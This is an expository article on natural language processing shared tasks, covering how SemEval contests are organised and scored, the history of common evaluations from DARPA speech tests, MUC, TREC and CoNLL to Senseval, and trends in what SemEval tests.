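# Shared tasks and benchmark culture in natural language processing

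## What is a shared task, and how is one run?

A shared task is a contest in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The organisers choose one problem, such as translating news from Czech into English, and publish worked examples. Research teams build systems that attempt the problem. The organisers then give every team the same new inputs, withhold the answers, and score each team's output with the same formula. Most teams write a short paper about their system, and the papers appear together in the proceedings of a workshop.

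SemEval, the International Workshop on Semantic Evaluation, is a yearly series of such contests about meaning in language, and the successor to an older series on word senses called Senseval. It ran twelve in 2026. The most popular was Task 9, on online polarization, where a system reads a post or comment and decides whether it expresses hostility between social, political or identity groups. Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 9*, report 22 languages, more than 110,000 annotated texts, over 1,000 participants, more than 10,000 submissions and 67 teams in the final results. The participant count needs some care. It adds up the sign-ups for three subtasks, which ran as separate competitions with 533, 344 and 185 entrants, and many teams entered more than one, so the number of distinct people was probably well below 1,000. (The submission counts by subtask also come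 to slightly less than the headline figure: 9,896.)

The *gold standard* is the set of human-made answers; in Task 9, these are the labels that annotators gave to each text. The *metric* is the formula that scores a system's outputs by comparing them with the gold standard. A *baseline* is a simple or already familiar system whose score entrants ought to beat. Resnik and Lin (2010), in *Evaluation of NLP Systems*, compare it to the placebo group in a drug trial and say that a system that cannot beat random guessing, or beat always giving the most common answer, most likely has something fundamentally wrong with it. The *state of the art* (SOTA) is the best score published so far on a given test.

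A *benchmark* is a fixed dataset with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems, whether or not it is part of a contest. A *leaderboard* is a public table that ranks systems by their benchmark scores. In a contest, everyone submits within the same few days, on inputs that nobody has seen, and the ranking is final after the closing date. A standing benchmark stays open, so a researcher can run a new system on the same test data ten years later and compare the result with earlier ones, though usually nobody counts how many attempts it took. Contest data often becomes a standing benchmark. Resnik and Lin observed in 2010 that translation researchers kept testing on old test sets from the evaluations of NIST, the US standards institute, and that researchers on parsing (working out the grammatical structure of sentences) repeatedly used one section of *Wall Street Journal* text.

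### Proposing a task

A SemEval contest begins more than a year before its workshop, with a proposal of at most three pages. For the 2027 round, SemEval set a deadline of 13 April 2026 and promised decisions by 25 May. Reviewers with expertise in the area consider whether the problem is new, whether enough teams will want to enter, and whether the data will be ready on time, legal to share and consistently labelled. They also look for room for improvement over the baselines, since teams' scores would barely differ on a solved problem. SemEval prefers new problems to reruns, and a rerun has to add something substantially new.

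SemEval rejects without review any proposal that has only one organiser, and recommends three or four because the work is heavy. Nobody may lead two tasks. The data must have a licence that permits research use, and tasks that aim to identify particular people are not allowed. If organisers miss the main deadlines, their task may be cancelled. Acceptance rates vary between series. IberLEF, which runs similar contests for Spanish and related languages, accepted 17 of 21 proposals for 2026.

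### Making the gold standard

Most of the work goes into the data. *POLAR* (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, 2025), the dataset paper behind Task 9, describes how native speakers drew up keyword lists for each language, often around particular events (the Tigray War for Amharic, the Kenyan elections for Swahili), and used them to collect texts. Just over half came from X (formerly Twitter), and the rest from news sites, Bluesky, YouTube, Reddit and elsewhere. For some languages the team also used a language model to pick out texts that looked polarized, so the proportion of polarized texts in the dataset, which ranges from 11 percent in Hausa to 91 percent in Khmer, doesn't show how common polarization is online.

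Annotators then decided whether each text was polarized and, if so, along what line (political, racial or ethnic, religious, gender or sexual, or other) and by what rhetorical means, such as stereotyping or dehumanization. These three questions became the three subtasks. Some annotators were crowd workers from Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and others were native speakers whom the team recruited and trained. In one text, the writer boasts of a tan from Bodrum and of never queuing at the hospital. All three annotators took this as a jab at the supposed privileges of immigrants and marked the text as polarized. They disagreed about another text, a question about whether new citizens should have to wait ten years before voting.

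To measure how often annotators agree, researchers correct for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Resnik and Lin give the general form

$$\frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

where $A_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $A_e$ the share expected by chance. Two annotators who agree on 80 texts out of 100, where coin flips would have given 50, get (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. SemEval demands "sufficient" agreement but names no threshold. In Task 9 the values go from 0.83 for Khmer through 0.39 for English down to 0.13 for Burmese and 0.10 for German (the German figure uses a slightly different measure), even though the team kept only those crowd workers who had reached 0.8 in pilot rounds.

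Naseem and colleagues argue that low agreement can reflect real ambiguity and cultural difference instead of error. That seems fair about people, but the scoring rule still treats one set of labels per text as correct, and a second group of German annotators might have produced a rather different answer key. The Burmese result is odder. Resnik and Lin describe human agreement as the usual ceiling on system performance in labelling tasks, yet the best Burmese system scored 0.891. The final Burmese labels must follow some regular pattern that the agreement figure doesn't reflect.

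### Training, development and test data

The organisers split the finished dataset into three parts that do not overlap. Teams train their systems on the *training data*, which includes the answers. They use the *development data*, a smaller portion, to check progress and adjust settings. The organisers use the *test data* only for final scoring, and teams see its inputs but not its answers. Task 9 had 73,681 texts for training, 3,687 for development and 33,288 for testing, or roughly 67, 3 and 30 percent.

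Keeping the training and test data separate matters because the score should predict how well a system will do on new text. A program that memorised the training answers would score perfectly on the training data but might be useless on anything else. Resnik and Lin treat it as a basic principle that nothing in the test data may inform the system.

SemEval's calendar follows the same order. For the 2027 round, it asked organisers for sample data by 15 July 2026, training data by 1 September and finished test data, for internal use only, by 1 December. Organisers also supply a program that checks the format of submissions, a standard scorer and a working baseline, which makes it easier for newcomers to enter. Anyone may enter, alone or in a team. Participation is free, according to SemEval's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

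### Open and closed tracks

Many contests have separate tracks because teams may want to train on more than the organisers supply. In a closed track, entrants may train only on the official data, while an open track also allows other data and tools, though never the test answers. For a contest on detecting sexist text, *Closed Track Competitions*, from the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence (OFAI), excludes extra data labelled for sexism, any model trained on such data, and any large language model whose exact training data is unknown. OFAI's *Open Track Competitions* allows extra labelled data and models trained on it, provided these are publicly available under an open licence. A closed track is better for comparing methods because every team has learned from the same examples, while an open track gives a better idea of how well anyone can currently do the job.

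Large language models have made it harder to check that test data has stayed out of training, because their makers train them on enormous amounts of text and seldom publish the contents. TREC, a long-running series of contests on search, had a 2025 track on finding things that a user only half remembers. The track's organisers asked teams whether they were certain that no test data had gone into training their models. Such assurances are becoming steadily harder to give, according to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue track* (2026). Of the 32 submissions, 18 used only the official training data, six added other data, and eight used only other data.

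Some organisers now restrict the model instead of the data. The *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) describes a 2025 contest on judging the quality of chatbot conversations, in which entrants could use only open-source language models with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough gauge of its size). The organisers wanted more inventive methods than prompting the largest commercial systems.

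### Precision, recall and F1

The plainest metric is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. It misleads when one answer is much commoner than the other, so many contests use F1, which combines two other quantities. Suppose a system reads 100 posts, of which annotators marked 40 as polarized, with these (invented) results:

| | Gold standard: polarized | Gold standard: not polarized |
|---|---|---|
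| **System: polarized** | 30 | 20 |
| **System: not polarized** | 10 | 40 |

The system raised 50 alarms and 30 were correct. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct:

$$P = \frac{30}{30 + 20} = 0.60$$

There were 40 polarized posts to find and it found 30. *Recall* is the share found:

$$R = \frac{30}{30 + 10} = 0.75$$

A system can push either one up at the expense of the other, by raising an alarm only when it is nearly certain or by raising one for every post. F1 is their harmonic mean:

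$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. With perfect precision and a recall of 0.1, the ordinary average would be a respectable 0.55, but F1 is 0.18. (There is a general version with a weight for recall. Resnik and Lin give the example of legal research, where missing a single overturned precedent can sink an argument, so recall deserves the heavier weight.)

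Task 9 used *macro-F1*, the plain average of the F1 scores for each class. For the "not polarized" class in the table, precision is 40/50 and recall is 40/60, which gives an F1 of 0.73. Averaging the F1 scores across classes gives a macro-F1 of about 0.70.

The Khmer data shows why this was a sensible choice. Because 91 percent of the texts are polarized, a program that always answers "polarized" is 91 percent accurate. Its F1 is about 0.95 on the polarized class and zero on the other, so its macro-F1 is just under 0.48. In Naseem and colleagues' experiments for the dataset paper, three of six trained models scored exactly 47.58 percent on Khmer, the same as a program that always answers "polarized", and they had almost certainly learned to do only that.

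### The evaluation window and the ranking

During the development phase of Task 9, each participant could submit up to 999 times on the contest website, Codabench, and see the scores on an open leaderboard. SemEval announced that the evaluation phase would run from 25 January to 2 February 2026. In that phase, the leaderboard was closed and each participant had five submissions, of which only the last counted.

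Such limits are normal, because a team that could make unlimited submissions and see each score could work towards the hidden answers by trial and error. The number of submissions allowed varies by task. Task 5 of the same year, on word meanings in ambiguous sentences, allowed one a day (Gehring, 2026, *Evaluation Phase Starting Now*).

The organisers ranked Task 9 systems separately for each language, with no overall winner. In the first subtask, a team from the University of Tokyo came first in 8 of the 22 languages. The baseline was LaBSE, an existing multilingual model that the organisers trained separately on each language. The best entry beat it easily in Italian (0.730 against 0.564) and modestly in English (0.825 against 0.773), but only matched it in Persian, at 0.835.

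SemEval encourages teams to write a paper but does not require it, and the organisers of Task 9 published results only for teams that wrote one. In the first subtask, 56 of 79 teams did. The team ranked first was therefore the best of those 56, and readers cannot tell whether any of the other 23 did better.

### Papers, review and proceedings

A *system description paper* is a short paper in which a team explains its entry. SemEval's *Paper Submission Requirements* allow five pages for a single task and prescribe the form of the title, which is why so many papers have titles like Macko, Debnath and Simko's *mdok-style at SemEval-2026 Task 9*. That team further trained mid-sized language models on the task's polarization data. Kadasi, Tiwari and Singh (2026), in *Lingo_Research_Group at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, did no training and instead compared twelve ways of wording the instructions to a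 model. Each team came first in one language of the first subtask, mdok-style in Italian and Lingo_Research_Group in Polish.

SemEval asks authors to describe their system in enough detail for others to rebuild it, and to focus more on analysis than on their ranking. They should remove parts of the system one at a time to see which ones helped, and examine its errors. The best paper award need not go to the highest scorer.

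Participants review one another's papers in a process the organisers manage, and authors' names are visible throughout. The standard for acceptance is lower than at a main conference. SemEval accepts a paper if reviewers find scientific value in it, even if the system scored poorly. Task 9 produced 69 system papers, three of them from one team.

The organisers write the *overview paper*, which can be up to nine pages long. It describes the data and scoring, gives the results and compares the methods. For Task 9, Naseem and colleagues concluded that no single method dominated. Some of the strongest teams retrained one language model, some combined several, and others combined smaller and older models with careful tuning for each language. All these papers go into the workshop proceedings, which are free to read online.

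Organisers also have to keep the data available after the contest, preferably in a public archive. Reviewers of a task proposal consider whether later researchers will be able to test on the same data in the same way. Anyone can now run a new system on Task 9's English texts and try to beat 0.825, without a deadline or the five-submission limit.

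## Why did language researchers start competing on common tests?

American language researchers began competing on common tests in the mid-1980s, largely because the government would rarely fund them otherwise. Federal agencies had funded machine translation in the 1950s and speech recognition in the 1970s, and were disappointed with both.

### John Pierce and the loss of funding

The first public demonstration of machine translation was in 1954. Church and Rau (1995), in *Commercial Applications of Natural Language Processing*, treat the boom and bust that followed as a warning against excessive optimism. Some early doubts came from insiders. Hirst (2013) counts Yehoshua Bar-Hillel among the critics, and he had worked on the problem since 1951 and was the first person to do so full time. In 1964 the agencies funding the research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee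 (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs, to review it.

*Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) summarises the findings of ALPAC's 1966 report. The committee found that demand for translation was lower than people supposed, and that there were enough human translators to meet it. Readers took longer to read machine output and understood less of it, even after a person had corrected it, and the corrections made the whole job more expensive than ordinary human translation. The committee wanted the government to support computational linguistics as a science, without expecting this to improve machine translation. It also recommended tools to help human translators and research on how to measure translation quality.

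Research on machine translation in the US nearly stopped for more than a decade. *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021) recounts that the field's professional society dropped "Machine Translation" from its name in 1968 and became the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

Pierce turned to speech in 1969, in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" He thought people did very well with keyboards and punched cards, and compared wanting to talk to computers with insisting that a car obey a command meant for horses. His more lasting complaint was about method. Liberman (2018), in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, quotes the harshest passages. Pierce wrote that the typical engineer built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and that nobody learned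 anything definite from it: "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." He added that the field raised money by glamour and deceit, which blinded the people who took the funds as much as those who gave them.

Pierce is harder to blame for the loss of speech funding than for the loss of translation funding. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, funded a programme on speech understanding until the mid-1970s, several years after Pierce's letter, and then stopped funding speech research for a decade. Disappointment with that programme may have mattered as much as anything Pierce wrote.

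### Money on condition of measurement

In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) credit Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, with reviving funding in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation. They believe nobody in America could have got money for any other sort of programme at the time.

Some of the credit for common testing belongs to Commander Allen Sears and David Pallett, because the first rounds took place before Wayne was a manager at DARPA. AI Magazine (2020) gives his terms there as 1988 to 1992 and 2001 to 2005. According to Baumann's foreword to *Speech Recognition* (1986), Sears was managing the agency's new speech recognition programme when it held a workshop in February 1986. He told the groups to build on each other's successful work instead of duplicating it, and closed the meeting by putting Pallett, of the National Bureau of Standards (renamed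 NIST two years later), in charge of performance evaluation and data collection. Wayne spent a long career in defence and intelligence and may well have pressed for testing from elsewhere in government.

Carnegie Mellon University and the company BBN took part in the March 1987 round. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) describes what they had to do. BBN had written sentences about managing naval resources, and Texas Instruments had recorded people reading them. The original plan called for 1,200 test recordings for systems trained on one speaker's voice and another 1,200 for systems meant to work with anyone. Computers were too slow for that, so the Bureau chose 100 of each. In a live test, visitors also read sentences aloud, waiting for the machine to recognise each one before reading the next. The systems processed three to five sentences in half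 an hour.

Laboratories had to agree even on how to count words. Under Pallett's conventions, HONG-KONG was one word, BERING STRAIT was two, and 1987 was three if it was a date. Without such rules, error rates from different laboratories would not have been comparable.

The round was loosely controlled by later standards. Each site scored its own output with its own software. Both sites had the full list of 2,200 sentences from which the test was drawn, and in some cases the grammars that limited what a system could recognise were fitted to that list, including the test sentences. Pallett also allowed repeated runs on the test recordings to compare techniques, and conceded that so many runs amounted to training on the test. Four more rounds followed by October 1989, and the organisers introduced a standard scoring procedure during that time.

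### The common task method

Liberman, a linguist who has taken part in DARPA's language programmes since the 1980s, calls the resulting way of organising research the *common task method*. The organisers write a definition of the task and an evaluation plan in consultation with researchers, and publish both before work begins. They share the data but hold back the test portion, as SemEval's organisers still do. The program that computes the metric is also published at the start, so that nobody can pick a flattering measure afterwards. A neutral body, usually NIST, runs the evaluation.

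Each round normally ends in a workshop. Cieri and colleagues stress that participants at these workshops have to explain what they changed in their systems and how much each change helped. Participants can also argue about the data and the scoring, and the organisers adjust both for the next round.

Entry is open, at least in the mature form of the method. By late 1993, volunteers from Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom were taking part in the speech tests alongside the agency's contractors, according to *Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program* (DARPA was then called ARPA). Liberman (2016), in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, describes the whole arrangement as a DARPA invention. That seems right for the combination of practices and for its use in managing contracts, though researchers on document search had been sharing test questions and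 answers since the 1960s.

Sponsors had good reason to like common tests. Outsiders applied a fixed metric to data the contractor had never seen, which left little room for the glamour and deceit Pierce had described. Contractors also had to disclose their methods, so other people could learn something even from a poor system. Liberman thinks these rules allowed funding to start. It continued because officials could point to scores that improved from one round to the next.

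The effect on daily work was harder to foresee. Because the scoring program was automatic and public, researchers could change something in a system, score it on the development data, and keep the change if the score improved. Liberman says this was a new idea to many of them, and that people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Shared data and a shared metric also made results from different laboratories easy to compare and build on. Many groups found this valuable enough to join without funding, as the foreign volunteers did in 1993.

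Liberman also argues that the method favoured statistics over hand-written rules. Because speech and text are full of ambiguity, a program that must always give an answer does better if it has estimated from data how likely each possible answer is. Good estimates need many examples, which made shared data more valuable and gave people another reason to take part.

The timing is at least consistent with this. At the 1986 workshop, a Carnegie Mellon group described sorting pictures of speech sounds into piles and then working out by eye which features would tell the piles apart. Church and Liberman recall very few statistical papers at ACL conferences in 1990, and very few of any other kind ten years later. But IBM's speech group had been working statistically since the 1970s without DARPA's tests, and computers were getting faster and electronic text more plentiful all the while. The contests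 probably sped up a change that had other causes as well. (How much of the later progress they explain is a harder question.)

Statistical methods needed more data than most companies could afford, and university groups risked dropping out of the research altogether. In 1992 DARPA therefore gave the University of Pennsylvania a grant to found the Linguistic Data Consortium, which collects and distributes recordings, texts and annotations. The grant required the consortium to become self-supporting. Members pay an annual fee and get everything released that year. By 2022 the consortium's catalogue held more than 900 datasets.

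### Resistance to being tested

Liberman remembers two kinds of objection. Sceptics who agreed with Pierce said that you can't turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure. Researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade, told exactly what to do and then tested on it over and over.

People who wanted evaluation also had more technical doubts. About fifty researchers and officials met in Pennsylvania in December 1988 to discuss how to test systems that process language. Palmer and Finin (1989) reported in *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems* that there were few working systems apart from programs that let people query a database in English, and that these few did different jobs by different means. Researchers had not agreed on training sets or test sets. Even groups that measured their systems could often compare them only with their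 own earlier versions.

The workshop distinguished two kinds of evaluation. A *black box* evaluation checks only whether a system produces the right output for a given input. A *glass box* evaluation examines the system's internal workings, such as which constructions its grammar covers or how it works out what a pronoun refers to. Developers wanted glass box evaluation because it would show them what to fix. It looked feasible for parsing, since people could mark up sentences with their correct structure and compare a parser's output with the markup. But it was close to hopeless for meaning. Palmer and Finin report that there were as many ways of representing the meaning of a sentence as there were systems, so nobody could say what a correct internal representation would be.

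The remaining option was black-box evaluation, which used performance on a practical task as a proxy for understanding. Palmer and Finin accepted that users cared about this performance, but they saw two problems. A group could not be tested until it had built a complete application, which few had the resources to do, and the score would then depend on much besides language. For example, in a test held in June 1989, a system that handled 60 percent of the linguistic phenomena robustly could score higher than one that handled 80 percent under ideal conditions.

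The meeting produced two firm agreements, on the design of that 1989 test and on the field's need for a large body of annotated text. The second soon led to the Penn Treebank, whose *Wall Street Journal* sentences researchers used to test parsers for decades. Most of the other proposals, including ones for database questions and text generation, had no funding and made no progress at the time.

### The Message Understanding Conferences

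The 1989 test was the second Message Understanding Conference, known as MUCK-II and later as MUC-2. Beth Sundheim of the Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego ran it. The first meeting, in 1987, had been exploratory. Each group chose its own output format, and nobody scored the results. For the second, Sundheim proposed a training set of 100 messages and two test sets of 20 and 10 messages.

In the task, called *template filling*, a system had to extract certain facts from naval messages about sightings and engagements, such as who did what to whom and where, and enter them in a fixed form. This avoided the disagreement over meaning, because every system had to produce the same form, whether it parsed every sentence in full or just looked for key phrases. A person could fill in the form too. Systems from New York University, SRI, Unisys and General Electric all performed the task with quite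 different internal representations.

For MUC-3, in 1991, Sundheim replaced the naval messages with news reports about terrorism in Latin America. Suppose a report said that a bomb had damaged a power company's office in Lima and that police blamed a guerrilla group. The system would have to fill in a form with the type of attack, the date, the place, the suspected perpetrators, the target and the damage. If an article described no relevant attack, the system had to leave the form empty. Fifteen sites took part, including defence contractors such as Hughes, large companies such as General Electric, and universities such as the University of Massachusetts at Amherst. MUC-4 kept the subject in 1992 and added slots to the form. It also adopted the F-measure, the general form of F1, from research on document search.

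The forms kept growing. MUC-5, in 1993, covered business joint ventures and microchip manufacturing, in English and Japanese, and the English joint-venture task alone had 47 slots. Teams spent much of their time learning about joint ventures, just as Palmer and Finin had feared. So for MUC-6, in 1995, the organisers split off smaller tasks that would be useful on any subject. One was to find the names of people, organisations and places (*named entity recognition*), and another was to work out which expressions refer to the same thing. They still set a full template task, on changes of company management, but gave teams only about a month to prepare for it. The best F-score was about 96 percent on names, but only in the mid-fifties on the full template.

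The Message Understanding Conferences ended with MUC-7 in 1998. Their smaller tasks continued, partly because a university group could enter one without building a whole application.

### TREC and the older tests of document search

Common tests began earlier in document search. In the 1960s Cyril Cleverdon, librarian at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, wanted to know which way of indexing papers worked best. He assembled 1,400 papers, mostly on aerodynamics, collected a couple of hundred questions from researchers, and obtained judgments of which papers were relevant to each question. Anyone with the collection could run a search method on the same questions and compute its precision and recall. Researchers reused this collection and others like it for the next 25 years.

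These collections were much smaller than real archives, and laboratories used them in different ways, so results were still hard to compare. In 1992 NIST, with DARPA's support, held the first Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), led by Donna Harman. Twenty-five groups took part, using a collection of about 740,000 documents.

At that size nobody could read every document for every question, so TREC used *pooling*. Each group submitted a ranked list of documents for each question, the organisers merged the top of all the lists, and assessors judged only the documents in that pool. The assessors therefore produced the answers after the systems had run, whereas annotators for MUC or SemEval prepare them beforehand. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant, which can lower the score of a later system that finds good documents every earlier one missed. The judgments are therefore more trustworthy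 when the entrants use very different methods, which gave TREC a practical reason to want many kinds of participants. TREC also forbade entrants to advertise their results, to discourage commercial use of the rankings.

### The CoNLL tasks

DARPA or NIST backed MUC, TREC and the speech tests. Academics showed that they could run such contests themselves at the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL). Its first shared task, in 1999, was to find noun phrases. In 2000, teams had to divide sentences into short phrases of all types. The organisers took the data from the Penn Treebank, so they didn't have to pay anyone to annotate it.

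CoNLL was a meeting about machine learning, so its tasks only required teams to train a program. They didn't need to build a user interface or know about naval operations. The organisers adopted named entity recognition from MUC, using Spanish and Dutch in 2002 and English and German in 2003, and asked for methods that would work in any language. Teams entered sixteen systems in 2003. Later tasks covered *semantic roles* (who did what to whom in a sentence) and, in 2006 and 2007, parsing in many languages.

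Researchers kept using the data for years after the shared tasks ended. Liberman compares two works by Fernando Pereira. Pereira's 1982 doctoral thesis used formal logic to analyse English questions to a database. In 2016, Pereira and colleagues at Google reported a neural network for linking names in text to entries in a knowledge base, and their evidence was that it beat the state of the art on CoNLL's 2003 data and three later shared tasks.

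### From Senseval to SemEval

Meaning had been further from an agreed test than any other topic at the 1988 workshop. Martha Palmer, who organised that workshop, returned to the problem with Marc Light in April 1997, in a workshop called "Tagging with Lexical Semantics: Why, What, and How?" By then annotated text had transformed parsing and part-of-speech tagging, and many participants hoped it would do the same for meaning.

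Researchers had worked for decades on *word sense disambiguation*, which means deciding, for example, whether "bank" in a given sentence is a financial institution or the side of a river. Until about 1990 they mostly argued from a few examples, and after that they tested on small sets of words they chose themselves. Philip Resnik and David Yarowsky proposed a common evaluation, including partial credit for a system that confuses two closely related senses. Adam Kilgarriff, a British dictionary specialist who went on to lead the resulting exercise, recalled wide agreement that the field needed evaluation.

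Senseval copied the general design of MUC. Teams ran their programs on English, French or Italian in the summer of 1998 and met that September at Herstmonceux Castle in Sussex. A dictionary provided a fixed list of possible answers, as the template had in MUC, so that annotators and programs could choose from the same options whatever theory of meaning anyone held. The options themselves were open to dispute. Kilgarriff himself had argued in print the year before against the idea of a fixed set of word senses independent of the purpose for which someone draws them up.

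Eighteen systems entered the English task at the first Senseval, and the best chose the right sense of a word about three times in four. Senseval-2, in 2001, had tasks in about a dozen languages, from Basque to Japanese. In 2004, the organisers of Senseval-3 went beyond word senses and added tasks on semantic roles and on turning sentences into logical formulas.

Other researchers working on meaning now wanted the same kind of test, and the name Senseval no longer described the contest. The organisers renamed it SemEval for the fourth round, held in Prague in 2007. Several of the 18 tasks still dealt with word senses, but others dealt with sentiment, expressions of time, and metonymy, as when a journalist writes "Brussels" and means the European Commission.

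## How much have shared tasks grown, and what do they test?

The Prague meeting of 2007 produced 111 papers, up from 41 at Senseval-2 in 2001. The ACL Anthology, the field's free online archive, lists every volume of the series under *Lexical and Computational Semantics and Semantic Evaluation*, with 233 papers for 2019 and 330 for 2025. The rise was uneven, and the count fell from 301 in 2020 to 187 in 2021. In 2026, three tasks alone accounted for 130 system papers.

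SemEval ran fewer tasks in 2026 than in 2007, when there were 18, so the growth came from more teams entering each one. (NLP as a whole also grew a great deal over these years, and the number of papers doesn't tell us whether contests took up a larger share of it.)

Shared tasks multiplied elsewhere too. In *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (2021), Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues counted 67 at three conferences in 2020: 27 at COLING and 20 each at ACL and EMNLP. They cite an earlier count of just over 100 for the whole of 2014 to 2016, but the comparison is rough because the two counts may not cover the same meetings. Of the 138 respondents to their 2017 survey of researchers who had entered a shared task, four in five had done so more than once and a third at least five times, though people who like shared tasks were probably more likely to answer.

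Some series specialise in a subject or a language. BioCreative has set tasks on biomedical papers since 2004, and EVALITA has tested systems for Italian since 2007. ACL's *shared task* page shows the current range. In HIPE-2026, part of the European series CLEF, systems had to determine whether a person had been in a particular place, using old newspapers in four languages, including Luxembourgish. NTCIR, a Japanese series that began in 1998, has 14 tasks in its present round, on subjects including radiology reports, emergency calls and farming. A contest for a 2027 workshop involves grammatical annotation of sentences in Natugu, Gitksan and other languages that linguists are still documenting.

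In the AbjadMed shared task in spring 2026, teams sorted medical questions, all in Arabic, into 82 categories, dozens of which had fewer than ten examples. The Anthology's page *Other Workshops and Events (2026)* includes a paper from the team that came 13th.

### What SemEval tested from 2012 to 2019

In *What is SemEval evaluating?*, Wysocki, Florea and Freitas (2020) recorded by hand the inputs, outputs, metrics, languages and number of teams submitting results for each of the 96 tasks in eight SemEval editions. Team entries rose from 62 in 2012 to 646 in 2019, counting a team once for each task it entered. Nearly all the late growth was in *sentiment analysis*, where a system identifies the opinion or emotion a text expresses.

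| Teams submitting results | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 88 | 167 | 542 |
| All other tasks | 132 | 115 | 104 |
| Total | 220 | 282 | 646 |

(Wysocki and colleagues print the middle row and the 2019 figures. The rest follows from their totals and growth rates.)

Sentiment analysis drew 84 percent of SemEval's teams in 2019, and without it SemEval would have been shrinking. The four sentiment tasks that year averaged about 135 teams each. A task on answering mathematics questions drew three teams, and a task the year before on interpreting expressions of time drew one.

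Wysocki and colleagues suspect that ready-made machine learning libraries explain much of the difference. These libraries suit *classification*, in which a system picks a label from a short list, and most sentiment tasks are of this kind. Participation figures are consistent with this explanation. Up to 2017, tasks that required elaborate outputs, such as a timeline, a program or a graph of a sentence's meaning, attracted 8.3 teams on average, against 13.9 for tasks with simpler outputs. In 2018 and 2019, the averages were 7 for elaborate outputs and 43.5 for simpler ones.

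F1 was by far the most common of the 29 metrics that organisers used over the eight years. Across all the subtasks, it appeared 105 times, compared with 51 for recall, 49 for precision and 26 for accuracy. When organisers reported recall and precision, it was nearly always to break down F1. Twelve metrics appeared only once, and organisers asked people to judge the outputs only twice. F1 works best when a program can match a system's answers to the gold standard one by one, which is easy for labels and names but much harder for a summary. This gives organisers who want a quick automatic ranking some reason to choose a labelling task.

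Of the 96 tasks, 63 used only English, three used only Chinese and 30 used more than one language. Spanish appeared in 16 tasks, French and Italian in ten each, and Arabic and German in eight each. Languages other than English became less common towards the end, appearing 14 times in 2017, five times in 2018 and three times in 2019. The most common input was a paragraph, about 60 percent of those paragraphs were tweets, and a typical entry in 2019 probably labelled English tweets.

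### Easy entry and frontier research

Wysocki and colleagues think SemEval has two conflicting purposes, teaching newcomers and advancing research on meaning. Students and other newcomers need a manageable first project with a familiar problem, clean data and software that works immediately, while researchers need problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, or perhaps even how to score. Teams choose their own tasks and tend to pick the familiar ones. When a hard task draws only three entrants, or one, researchers have little to compare. Wysocki and colleagues think teaching was overshadowing research by 2019. They recommend that SemEval prioritize tasks with a clear claim to novelty and separate teaching contests from research contests.

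It is unclear from the figures whether sentiment analysis drew teams away from other tasks. Many of the 542 sentiment teams would presumably never have entered a task on mathematics. The fall from 132 to 104 elsewhere also has more ordinary explanations. Tasks on semantic similarity, inference and parsing had also attracted many teams to SemEval. There were an average of five a year up to 2017, but only two in 2018–2019. Specialised meetings also took some subjects away from SemEval, which had just four translation tasks in eight years because translation researchers had their own Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Organisers still propose unfamiliar problems. SemEval's 2027 round has a task on how word meanings change across ten historical periods, whereas earlier contests compared two.

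Researchers cited the less popular tasks less often. By 2019, papers outside SemEval had cited its task descriptions 6,958 times, and about three quarters of those citations went to sentiment analysis and the similarity, inference and parsing group. Wysocki and colleagues take the total as proof of scientific impact. It certainly shows that the tasks were used, since researchers cite a task description when they use its data, but they do that whether or not anyone learned much about language from the task.

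### Two contests in 2026

*SemEval-2026 Task 3* (Yu, Becker and colleagues, 2026) was another, more elaborate sentiment contest. It replaced the usual labels (positive, negative, neutral) with two numbers from 1 to 9. *Valence* is how negative or positive the feeling is, and *arousal* is how sluggish or excited it is. In the first subtask, a system received a sentence and the thing being discussed, such as the food in a restaurant review, and predicted both numbers. In the second, it also had to find the thing and the words that express the opinion ("food", "excellent"). In the third, it also had to identify a category, such as food quality. A separate track applied the first subtask to political and environmental topics.

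More than 400 people took part, and 42 teams appear in the results. Here too, harder subtasks attracted fewer teams. In the main track, 36 teams entered the first subtask, 22 the second and 20 the third.

For the second and third subtasks the organisers adapted F1. A system that found the right words, and the right category where the subtask required one, received a credit of

$$1 - \frac{\sqrt{(V_p - V_g)^2 + (A_p - A_g)^2}}{\sqrt{128}}$$

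instead of a full point. $V$ and $A$ are valence and arousal, $p$ marks the prediction and $g$ the gold standard, and $\sqrt{128}$ is the largest distance possible on the two scales. This is rather forgiving. A system that answers 5 and 5 every time, the middle of both scales, is never further from the truth than half the largest distance, so it gets at least half credit for every item it finds. The ranking probably depends more on finding the right words than on judging the feeling.

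The winners used quite different models. The team Takoyaki did best at extraction from English reviews. For each new sentence, it looked up similar training examples, gave them to Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, ran several variants of this process and kept the answers on which the variants agreed. PAI and TeleAI, which won most of the Russian, Ukrainian and Japanese rankings, further trained open Qwen models with 32 billion and 7 billion parameters. LogSigma came first on five of the 15 datasets for predicting the two numbers, using encoders (an older and usually much smaller type of model) for particular languages. Its typical error on English restaurant reviews was 1.10 points, compared with 2.15 for Kimi K2, a very large model to which the organisers gave a single example.

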